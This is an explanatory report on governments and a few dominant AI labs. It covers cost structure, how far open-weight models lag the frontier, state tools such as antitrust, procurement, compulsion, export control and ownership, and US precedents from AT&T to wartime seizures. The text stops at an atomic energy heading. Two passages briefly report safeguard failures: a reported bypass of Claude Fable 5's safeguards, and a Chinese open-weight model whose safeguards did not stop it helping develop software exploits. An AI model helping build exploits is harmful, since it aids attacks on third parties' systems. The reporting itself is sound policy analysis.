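# How governments respond to a few dominant AI developers: antitrust, partnership, compulsion and public ownership

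## AI developers, governments and the powers each holds

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Only a handful of these companies exist in late 2026, and most are American. Governments buy their models for offices, armed forces and intelligence agencies. They also fear that people could misuse the models, and they increasingly argue with the companies over who should ultimately decide how the models are built, released and used. States have had similar relationships with telephone companies, arms makers and chip manufacturers, and they mostly use the same tools with AI companies. A government can sue a company, buy from it, give it orders, restrict what it releases, or own it. The companies also have power, and much of it comes from how few of them there are.

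### The labs and the companies behind them

The three leading companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini. Their best public models score close together. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 55. Many other companies are trying to compete. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek in China and from Meta in the United States among those that Kimi overtook. Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

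Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The public offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI, still private, had cut its own target to $1.25 trillion.

Some of Anthropic's largest shareholders also sell to it and compete with it. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The prospectus also shows that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine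 months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs first. Several chip firms, including Nvidia and TSMC, also bought shares in a private sale.

As it grew, OpenAI had a similar dependence on Microsoft, which had invested close to $14 billion by late 2024 and was for a time its exclusive cloud supplier. Google DeepMind does not need to rent computing power from an outside company, because its parent company owns data centres and designs its own AI chips. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have looked into the cloud partnerships.

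The suppliers are more concentrated than the labs. According to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, in 2023 Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and the three largest cloud providers held 74 per cent of the cloud market. The brief also puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

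### Why there are so few

A few companies dominate AI development mostly because of its cost structure. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the standard economic treatment of the subject, separates three kinds of cost. Pre-training, which produces the general model, is a very large fixed cost. Adapting that model to a particular use is a smaller fixed cost. Running it for a customer costs comparatively little each time. The same general model can serve copy editors, programmers and travel agents, so a company can spread the cost of pre-training over many industries.

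A hypothetical $5 billion training run costs $5,000 per user for a company with one million users, and $50 per user for a company with 100 million. The company with more users can charge less for the same model, or put the difference into its next one.

By the same arithmetic, training costs limit how many companies can survive. Suppose each user pays $240 a year and costs $100 to serve, and the company has to recover a $5 billion training cost within a year, before the model becomes outdated. At $140 per user, it needs about 36 million users to break even, so a market of 200 million users has room for five such companies. If the cost of a competitive training run then triples to $15 billion and the market stays the same size, each company needs about 107 million users, and there is room for only one. If the market also triples, there is room for five again.

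Actual training costs have been rising at about that pace. Korinek and Vipra cite one estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on computing for leading models had grown roughly threefold a year. At that rate, the cost would reach nearly $4 billion in 2026. No company's accounts confirm this extrapolation, but it suggests that the invented example has the right order of magnitude. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs push the industry towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They also see the market for AI growing, and they do not claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster.

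A well-funded newcomer still has to obtain chips. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026), Küsters and Kullas name computing power as the industry's most significant bottleneck, two years after they first raised the concern. Moonshot, for example, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

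Researchers are similarly scarce. They take years to train, so higher salaries do not quickly produce more of them, and the best prefer to work where the chips and other good researchers already are. A new lab therefore has to pay a premium to hire from the leaders. Universities, which would normally train the next cohort, are losing staff to the same employers. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

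They also describe a mechanism they call an intelligence feedback loop. AI models now do part of the work of building new ones, so a lab with a better in-house model can build its next one faster. If further progress does not get harder too quickly, the lab's lead widens with every round. A strong loop would favour a single firm, whereas ordinary economies of scale favour a few large ones.

### How long a lead lasts

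So far no lab has kept a long lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. A model typically stays on the OECD's frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, which is consistent with these findings because a few firms can compete hard with one another.

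The best measure of how fast a lead erodes comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public closed model to reach a given score and the release of a major open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Older releases fall in the same range: Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag shows no clear trend over those years, even though the cost of building frontier models multiplied.

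Other tests give longer gaps.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (Chinese leader), 6 months (American leader) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

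Epoch AI, a research group, continuously tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in *Open-weight models*. The figures from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for work that no benchmark covers.

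All of these measurements put the lead at a matter of months, and a company whose advantage expires that quickly will struggle to behave like a monopolist. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found an open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30 per cent of the price. But the evidence is incomplete, because Raschka compares only public models and says that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The kind of feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe would run on those private models, and public scores would show it late. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models and argues that open models remain in permanent catch-up, because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On that view, a four-month lead is worth a lot, provided that the company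 can renew it.

The gap gives customers, including governments, other options, but it also means that a capability a government persuades a lab to withhold may be publicly available to download within a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it matched the cyber capabilities of a leading American model from February 2026. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits.

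### Five instruments of the state

American law gives the government five main ways to act on a frontier lab. Competition law, or antitrust, prohibits monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals that reduce competition. Purchasing, or procurement, covers what the government buys and the terms it sets as a buyer. Compulsion means legal orders, above all under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president order companies to prioritise government contracts and supply information. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available. Ownership can range from a few shares to the whole company.

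| Instrument | What it reaches | Who wields it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Mergers, exclusive deals, abuse of market power | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission bring cases; courts decide them |
| Purchasing | Terms of use inside government; exclusion of a supplier from government systems | Executive departments, chiefly the Pentagon, with money that Congress votes |
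| Compulsion | Priority for government orders; information about models, tests and data centres | The president, under powers that Congress has granted; courts can review the orders |
| Control over release | Timing of a launch, the list of permitted users, access from abroad | The executive, chiefly the Commerce Department through export controls; a general licensing system would need an act of Congress |
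| Ownership | Profits, votes, board seats, or all of the company's assets | The executive, with authority and money from Congress; courts settle compensation |

The instruments differ in speed. An antitrust case takes years and ends in a judge's ruling or a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the company accepts binding terms. Buying a company worth more than a trillion dollars would need an appropriation on a scale that Congress rarely considers. A department needs only days to cancel a contract or impose an export control, a rule that requires a licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. In a sudden dispute, the executive will naturally use the faster instruments first.

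These powers also differ in aim. Competition law deals with conduct in a market, so it can do little about a dangerous model from a small company. A purchasing term binds only a company that wants the contract. Governments have so far used compulsion mostly to get information. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

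### What the labs hold in return

- **Expertise.** The people who best understand a new model work for the company that trained it. An agency that wants to test the model, or adapt it for secret work, usually needs their help.
- **Staff who can leave.** A takeover transfers shares, buildings and machines. Engineers can resign the next morning, and rival employers will be glad to have them. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state has far more coercive power: a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.
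- **Infrastructure.** Models run in data centres that government offices and a growing part of the economy rely on. Much of this power belongs to the cloud companies. In 2026 Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and so helped to set off a government restriction on a model made by a company it part-owns.
- **Lobbying.** The OECD warns that dominant firms could shape the rules for their own market through undue influence.
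- **Access to courts.** A company can challenge an order, ask a judge to suspend it while the case runs, and demand compensation if the state takes its property.

How much leverage these powers give depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if the negotiation fails. A lab with plenty of commercial customers can do without a government contract, and a government can do without a particular lab if a rival offers a model of similar quality. If every closed lab refused the same request, the government could still run an open-weight model on its own machines. In December 2026, the US government's choices would be Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, or a stronger Chinese model that security officials would probably not want near classified work.

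### Owning a company and controlling it

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets into state ownership, with or without compensation. Soft nationalisation is growing state control over what a company does while its ownership stays private. Writers on AI often use "nationalisation" for both. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun in AI. The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and argues that it is more precise to ask who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

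The stretched definition combines ownership, which is a claim on a company's value, with control, the power to decide what the company does, and the two can work in opposite directions. Company law routinely separates them. Amazon and Google, for example, together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no votes because their shares are non-voting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the founders keep control through a single special share held by their own company, to which the preliminary filing assigned 50.1 per cent of the voting power.

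A state's control over an AI developer need not match its ownership stake. If it held 5 per cent of a lab through a passive fund, it would collect dividends but have no say over a launch. The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it restricted access to Fable 5 in 2026, yet it determined who could use the product. A golden share, a small state shareholding with special rights such as a veto over major decisions, gives a government a good deal of control with very little ownership.

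Kalash wants any public stake to be passive, held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended. He worries that a state that profits from a lab may become less willing to investigate it. A government that owns no shares but depends on one lab's models has a similar reason to be lenient, and rules about voting rights would not remove that reason.

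## Telephones, radio, chips and weapons, 1913 to 1993: concentrated industries on government terms

The US government has dealt with dominant companies in strategic industries for more than a century, and it has often let them stay dominant in exchange for something it wanted. Between 1913 and 1993 it accepted a telephone monopoly, helped to set up a radio company that controlled the main patents, paid chipmakers to do research together and encouraged weapons makers to merge. It usually got part of what it wanted but had more trouble getting the rest, particularly where the company had never made a written commitment.

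### AT&T: a monopoly with conditions

When Theodore Vail returned as president of the telephone company AT&T in 1907, he wanted to unite the country's telephone companies in one national system led by AT&T. AT&T bought local rivals and took control of Western Union, the largest telegraph company. These purchases brought it into conflict with the Justice Department, and the two sides settled out of court in December 1913. In the settlement, called the Kingsbury Commitment after the AT&T vice-president who signed the letter, the company promised to sell its stake in Western Union and to stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval. It also agreed to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines if they did not compete with it locally. In return, the government dropped its antitrust challenge.

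These terms left AT&T's own network intact, and the limit on buying rivals did not last. In 1921, two years after wartime federal control of the telephone system ended, Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let AT&T acquire competitors again with approval from the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. Congress had come to see local telephone service as a natural monopoly and a second set of wires as a waste of money. Regulators, rather than competition, were supposed to protect customers.

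The Justice Department tried again in 1949, asking a court to separate AT&T from its manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T and its local companies, together known as the Bell System, bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had almost nobody to sell to. But Western Electric also built air-defence missiles and managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Pentagon took AT&T's side. In 1952 Defense Secretary Robert Lovett asked the Justice Department to put the case on hold during the Korean War. His successor, Charles Wilson, told the attorney general in 1953 that splitting off Western Electric would harm military work.

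The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. In exchange, AT&T had to license all its existing patents royalty-free and its future patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except regulated communications and government work, so it could not sell computers even though its researchers had invented the transistor in 1947. A House antitrust subcommittee later attacked the settlement as far too lenient.

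The decree's patent clause opened about 7,800 patents, a little over 1 per cent of all US patents then in force. To measure its effect, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents of similar age, technical field and earlier citations, then compared how often later inventors cited each group. Inventions that built on Bell's patents increased relative to those that built on the matched patents, and the increase lasted. In a working paper of the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase at 17 per cent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

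The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. Newcomers to telecommunications could now use Bell's technology for free, but the largest customer still bought from its own factory. Free patents helped where there was an open market to sell into. Citations are an indirect measure of innovation, because companies might cite Bell more readily once they had no royalty to fear. But that would also have raised citations in telecommunications, where the study found no lasting effect.

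A third antitrust suit, filed in 1974, accused AT&T of obstructing competitors in equipment and long-distance service. The Pentagon again objected, and pressed for the case to be dropped. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators in 1981 that the military relied on AT&T's single, centrally managed network to communicate with its strategic forces. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop the case. Judge Harold Greene approved a settlement in August 1982, and it took effect in 1984. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones, but kept Western Electric and its long-distance business and could now enter the computer market. For the Pentagon's benefit, the regional companies had to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

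Defence work had thus given AT&T an advocate inside the government that was suing it. Researchers later studied what this pattern might imply for antitrust cases against AI companies. Frontier labs could find similar advocates in the agencies that use their models. The 1956 remedy would be harder to apply to AI labs. A patent publicly describes an invention, so Bell's licensees mostly needed permission to use it. AI labs keep the trained parameters of their best models secret, along with many of the methods behind them, so a court would have to order the labs to hand them over.

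### RCA: an American radio company at the Navy's request

In early 1919 the best transmitter for sending radio messages across an ocean was the Alexanderson alternator, made by General Electric (GE). The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it and offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, then another $1 million towards GE's development costs. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared that it would soon dominate radio too.

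On 7 and 8 April 1919 two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met GE's directors in New York and asked them not to sell, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). Bullard told Owen Young, a GE director, that President Wilson took an interest in the matter. Linwood Howeth, a retired naval captain, found no record of Bullard's instructions, so the extent of Wilson's involvement is uncertain. The officers had no legal order to show and relied on patriotism. Hooper recalled in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* in 1922 that Young became convinced it would be "unpatriotic" to go on with the British plan.

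GE broke off the talks, which left it with a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop and had no buyer. Its managers went to Washington and asked the Navy what to do with it. They and Navy officers agreed on a new American company to run an international radio service, and drafted a charter by the end of May. The Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly of long-distance radio. The government and GE would license their patents to each other, and a senior naval officer would attend board meetings.

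The charter went no further because Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels would not grant a monopoly without consulting the cabinet and Congress. He had wanted the government to own radio. GE went ahead without him. It bought out the British shareholders of Marconi's American subsidiary, who sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control anyway. GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

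RCA voluntarily adopted several of the Navy's conditions. Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the shares. RCA also asked Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views to the board. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings.

RCA then became the centre of a patent pool, in which companies share their patents. The Navy wanted this too. Different companies owned the rights to parts of the three-element vacuum tube, a device central to most radio equipment, so after the war nobody could legally make it without the others' consent. In January 1920 the Navy asked GE and AT&T to find a solution, and in July they licensed their radio patents to each other and to RCA. GE's rival Westinghouse joined in 1921. GE made 60 per cent of the equipment RCA sold and Westinghouse 40 per cent.

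The Navy had wanted an American company that would license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers, but RCA did not do so. It refused to sell tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who neither leased nor bought its equipment nor paid for its maintenance service. It also refused the exchange of licences that the Navy required before sharing more than 140 government patents. In January 1921 Hooper complained to Young that RCA's staff were trying to dictate what equipment the Navy should have. He could threaten to withdraw cooperation, but the Navy had no signed charter to enforce, and Bullard's seat on the board did not solve the problem.

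Howeth blames managers whom RCA had inherited from Marconi. That explanation is convenient for a naval historian, since the Navy's own officers had asked for a monopoly. One of them, Hooper, still thought a monopoly was necessary when Westinghouse joined RCA.

Once broadcasting became popular, the public had a complaint too, because RCA and its partners could not meet the demand for radio receivers and RCA was suing other manufacturers over patents. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. The House of Representatives ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1930. Under a consent decree in 1932, 13 years after the government had sponsored the combination, GE and Westinghouse had to give up their ownership of RCA.

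In 1919 officials saw a single machine as the key to radio and did not want a foreign rival to have it, much as their successors now think about advanced AI chips. They also had a technical reason to bring the radio companies together, because each held patents that could block the others. Frontier labs do not block one another in this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic can each build a leading model without a licence from the other.

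### Sematech: public money for joint research

By the 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese companies, which had done some research together in projects organised by their government. American companies were wary of copying this because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, and a company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. A venture that had notified the government in advance would owe only the actual damage. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation was one of the first groups to form under the law, and by the early 1990s it had a budget of about $55 million a year, according to the National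 Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992).

Sematech, the best-known of these ventures, also received public money. Fourteen American chip manufacturers formed it in 1987 and 1988 to improve how they made chips. A Pentagon advisory board had warned in 1987 that the industry's decline could endanger national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of a $200 million annual budget. Members paid 1 per cent of their semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a cap for the largest. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes these terms and adds that Sematech turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States.

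Sematech's federal money came from the defence budget, but its research was commercial. One of its industry backers told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was "not defense oriented", and argued that the country's defence needed a healthy chip industry. The government's terms were therefore loose. It did not commission any particular military chip, and Sematech's plans changed repeatedly in the first few years. Members increasingly used it to improve the machines and materials they bought from American suppliers. Three members left in 1992. Federal funding, which totalled about $850 million according to the National Academies, ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996.

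American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Sematech with helping to revive the industry and treats it as a model for the national research centre that Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. It is hard to know how much Sematech contributed, because the government had also negotiated a trade agreement with Japan in 1986 and growing demand for personal computers favoured American designs.

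Using data on chip companies from 1971 to 1993, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated how membership in Sematech, the chip research consortium, changed research spending as a share of sales. Members spent slightly less than they otherwise would have, though the result was only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the companies had mostly stopped duplicating one another's work. The saving was useful, but in their view it didn't justify government funding, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to fund it themselves.

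Flamm and Wang think this conclusion goes too far. The usual argument for a subsidy is that research has spillovers, or benefits to competitors, so each company does too little of it. Irwin and Klenow assumed that if members had joined to fund such research, their spending would have risen. But in the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, companies that coordinate their research may spend more or less, depending on how large the spillovers are, so the members' lower spending does not show why they joined. A separate study of share prices found signs that Sematech's technical announcements also benefited companies outside it, which is some evidence of spillovers.

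Sematech's members kept paying after the subsidy ended and contributed more than before, so they evidently found it worthwhile. These studies cannot show whether they would have started it without the government.

AI companies that want to work together on safety tests have a similar legal worry. The 1984 law, which Congress later extended, can cover this joint research, but it gives little protection to an agreement about when to sell a product. The comparison fails on funding. Sematech's members were losing to foreign competitors and asked for help, whereas Anthropic's share offering and private placement in November 2026 raised about 140 times what the government spent on Sematech in total, before adjusting for inflation.

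### Weapons makers: the dinner of 1993

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon had more suppliers than it could afford. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 heads of defence companies to dinner. Norman Augustine, then the head of Martin Marietta, described the evening in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023), a radio programme named after his term for the event. After the meal Perry showed a chart of how many companies the Pentagon expected to be able to keep in business for each of 16 types of equipment, including seven types for which it expected to keep only one.

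Perry wanted to cut overhead. A company with a half-empty factory still has to maintain the whole building, and it passes the cost on to its customer, so two full factories would be cheaper than four half-full ones. Perry did not tell any particular companies to merge, but he offered to reimburse part of the cost of restructuring, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs" because mergers led to job losses. Pentagon support could also help with the antitrust authorities. When they made trouble for Martin Marietta's purchase of GE's aerospace division, Augustine went to the Pentagon and said that if it wanted consolidation, it should tell the rest of the government to "get with the program".

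The value of defence mergers rose from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993, according to Korb's *Merger Mania* (1996). The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five. This famous figure is a little misleading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998) traces the five largest aerospace and electronics suppliers back to 51 separate companies, but some of these had been major subcontractors, and its five differ slightly from the Pentagon's. The department's figures for particular weapons are more informative.

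| Type of weapon | US suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The dinner probably gets too much blame for defence mergers. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, points out that the defence budget had been falling since the mid-1980s and that a Pentagon official had told executives in 1992 to expect mergers. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen by two-thirds between 1982 and 1987. Mullins also cites research finding that defence mergers followed the general merger wave more closely than they did defence spending. The Martin Marietta deal that Augustine complained about was public by November 1992, before the dinner. But Mullins accepts that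 the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and helped some escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied how the mergers affected the government as a customer. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000. The same merger could affect some product markets much more than others, depending on what the two companies had sold before, so they could compare heavily affected markets with the rest.

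They estimated that a merger between two companies with 10 per cent of a market each would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share spent through cost-plus contracts by 5 points. In these contracts the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee, so the company has less reason to economise.

They did not find a significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. They attribute this to the government being the main customer for these products, and sometimes the only one. A contractor that overcharged it on one aircraft would face the same buyer for the next contract. They inferred this explanation from the absence of a price rise, and their data stop in 2001. In 2022 the Pentagon agreed that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and prices, but it worried about weaker incentives to innovate and dependence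 on a single source, among other risks.

Policy had begun to change well before that. In 1998 the government moved to block Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman, which would have given one company 28 per cent of the Pentagon's combined procurement and research budgets. Officials feared that the merged company would have a near-monopoly in electronic warfare and would buy the radars and other systems for its aircraft from its own divisions, shutting out independent suppliers. Lockheed abandoned the deal. Augustine complained that nobody had told the industry the policy had changed.

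Perry came to regret the result. In Breaking Defense's *Perry Warns Against Industry Consolidation; Wary Of French Response to ISIL* (2015), he said that the huge companies had led to "less effective competition", although overhead costs had come down as he had hoped. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Defense Secretary Doubts Real Acquisition Reform* reports that he said he had never intended consolidation on such a scale. In 2015 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, publicly objected to further mergers after Lockheed bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky, though he conceded that the deal broke no antitrust rule. By 2022, nearly three decades after offering to help pay for mergers, the department was recommending closer scrutiny of any new ones.

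Perry's chart used much the same fixed-cost arithmetic that Korinek and Vipra apply to AI. But the Pentagon was the only American buyer for a stealth bomber, so a contractor had to keep it reasonably happy, whereas a frontier lab has plenty of commercial customers.

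## Seizure, state ownership and secrecy, 1917 to 2000

The US government has sometimes gone further than bargaining with companies. It took over the railways and telephones during the First World War, built and owned an atomic industry during the Second, and seized steel mills during the Korean War. In the 1990s it treated encryption software as a weapon and tried to keep it from leaving the country. To seize private property, the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes such property for public use, even temporarily.

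### The railways, 1917 to 1920

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, its railways had been short of money for years. The Interstate Commerce Commission had been reluctant to let rates rise with costs, so many companies had stopped expanding. War traffic then blocked the lines to the Atlantic ports. The companies tried to run their lines as a single system, but they could not borrow on reasonable terms, had too few workers, and suspected that their cooperation broke antitrust law (Cunningham, 1929, *Transportation*). At the end of December 1917, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 army funding act that allowed him to take over transport in wartime.

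Three months later, in the Federal Control Act, the U.S. Congress (1918) offered each company a yearly sum of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government would keep any railway earnings above that and return the property in about the same state of repair. A company that disputed the sum could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims, and could draw up to 90 per cent of the estimated amount while it waited. In effect, the government rented the railways without ever owning them. The industry had more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

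Federal managers cleared the congestion within a few months, and the railways carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year. But freight traffic was only about 1.8 per cent above the 1917 level, according to Burns in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. The 1918 act also gave the managers legal advantages that the companies had lacked, by suspending the antitrust laws and letting the government raise rates without lengthy hearings (Financial History, 2024). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from lifting these restrictions, which Congress could have done without a takeover.

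Over 26 months, the government spent $1.12 billion more than it took in. It also guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after they got their lines back, which cost another $536 million, according to official estimates that Time reported.

Both officials who ran the railways asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the unions supported public operation. Businesses that shipped goods wanted the old regulator back because it had kept rates lower. Wilson announced he would return the lines on 1 March 1920, and Congress passed a law that restored private operation but allowed the companies to cooperate more than before. During the Second World War the government left the railways to their owners, except for about three weeks from December 1943, when President Franklin Roosevelt seized them over a threatened strike.

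Payment based on past earnings suited an old industry with a long record of income. The same formula would give very little to the owners of a young AI company, whose shares are valuable mostly because investors expect future profits.

### The telephones, 1918 to 1919

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephone network since 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the war gave him a chance to run it. In June 1918 he told Congress that spies might use the network, and officials warned that a strike could cripple it. Supporters admitted that there was no emergency yet and presented the takeover power as a precaution that would expire with the war. President Wilson assured Congress that he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. The House approved the resolution 222 to 4. Wilson signed it on 16 July and ordered the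 takeover six days later, although the union had called off its strike. The resolution (reprinted in Cybertelecom, 2016) required just compensation but let the president set the amount.

The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network, so it left the companies' managers and staff in their jobs. In December Burleson handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. His contract with AT&T kept its dividend at $8 a share and made the government responsible for any losses.

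Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had feared he would no longer be able to raise money to expand. The head of Western Union told him the takeover was "your salvation", because the government could raise his prices for him. Within four weeks Burleson introduced installation charges, which AT&T had long wanted. He later raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and approved higher local rates. Ten states won court orders against some of the increases, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's war power covered local telephone rates too.

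Burleson also believed competing networks were wasteful. He told rival companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them, less than five years after AT&T promised in the Kingsbury Commitment to stop buying competitors. Janson and Yoo argue that historians have given Vail too much blame for the return of monopoly and Burleson too little.

Even with higher prices, the network lost money. The government paid the Bell System $9.2 million to cover its deficit, equal to 13 per cent of the system's other income for 1919, according to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010). An AT&T vice-president told Congress that costs had risen before rates did. The company also constantly needed new capital. In the first three months of 1919 it installed 168,000 telephones at an average investment of $150 each, or about $25 million in total.

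Burleson still hoped to keep the network. In a statement he drafted for Wilson in November 1918, he valued the Bell System at about $1.2 billion. He argued that the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies, and that the savings would pay for all the telephone and telegraph systems in about 25 years (Burleson, 1918, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*).

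By then he had few allies. Customers had expected a public service to be cheaper, state regulators had lost control of rates, and union members were striking against their own government. AT&T wanted its business back. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher prices. Congress returned the network at the end of July 1919.

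Janson and Yoo conclude that state operation works best when a technology is stable and needs little new investment. One year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for a general rule, since private companies were raising prices too. But their point about investment would apply strongly to AI, because a government that took over a frontier lab would have to keep paying for larger training runs or its models would fall behind.

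### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1979

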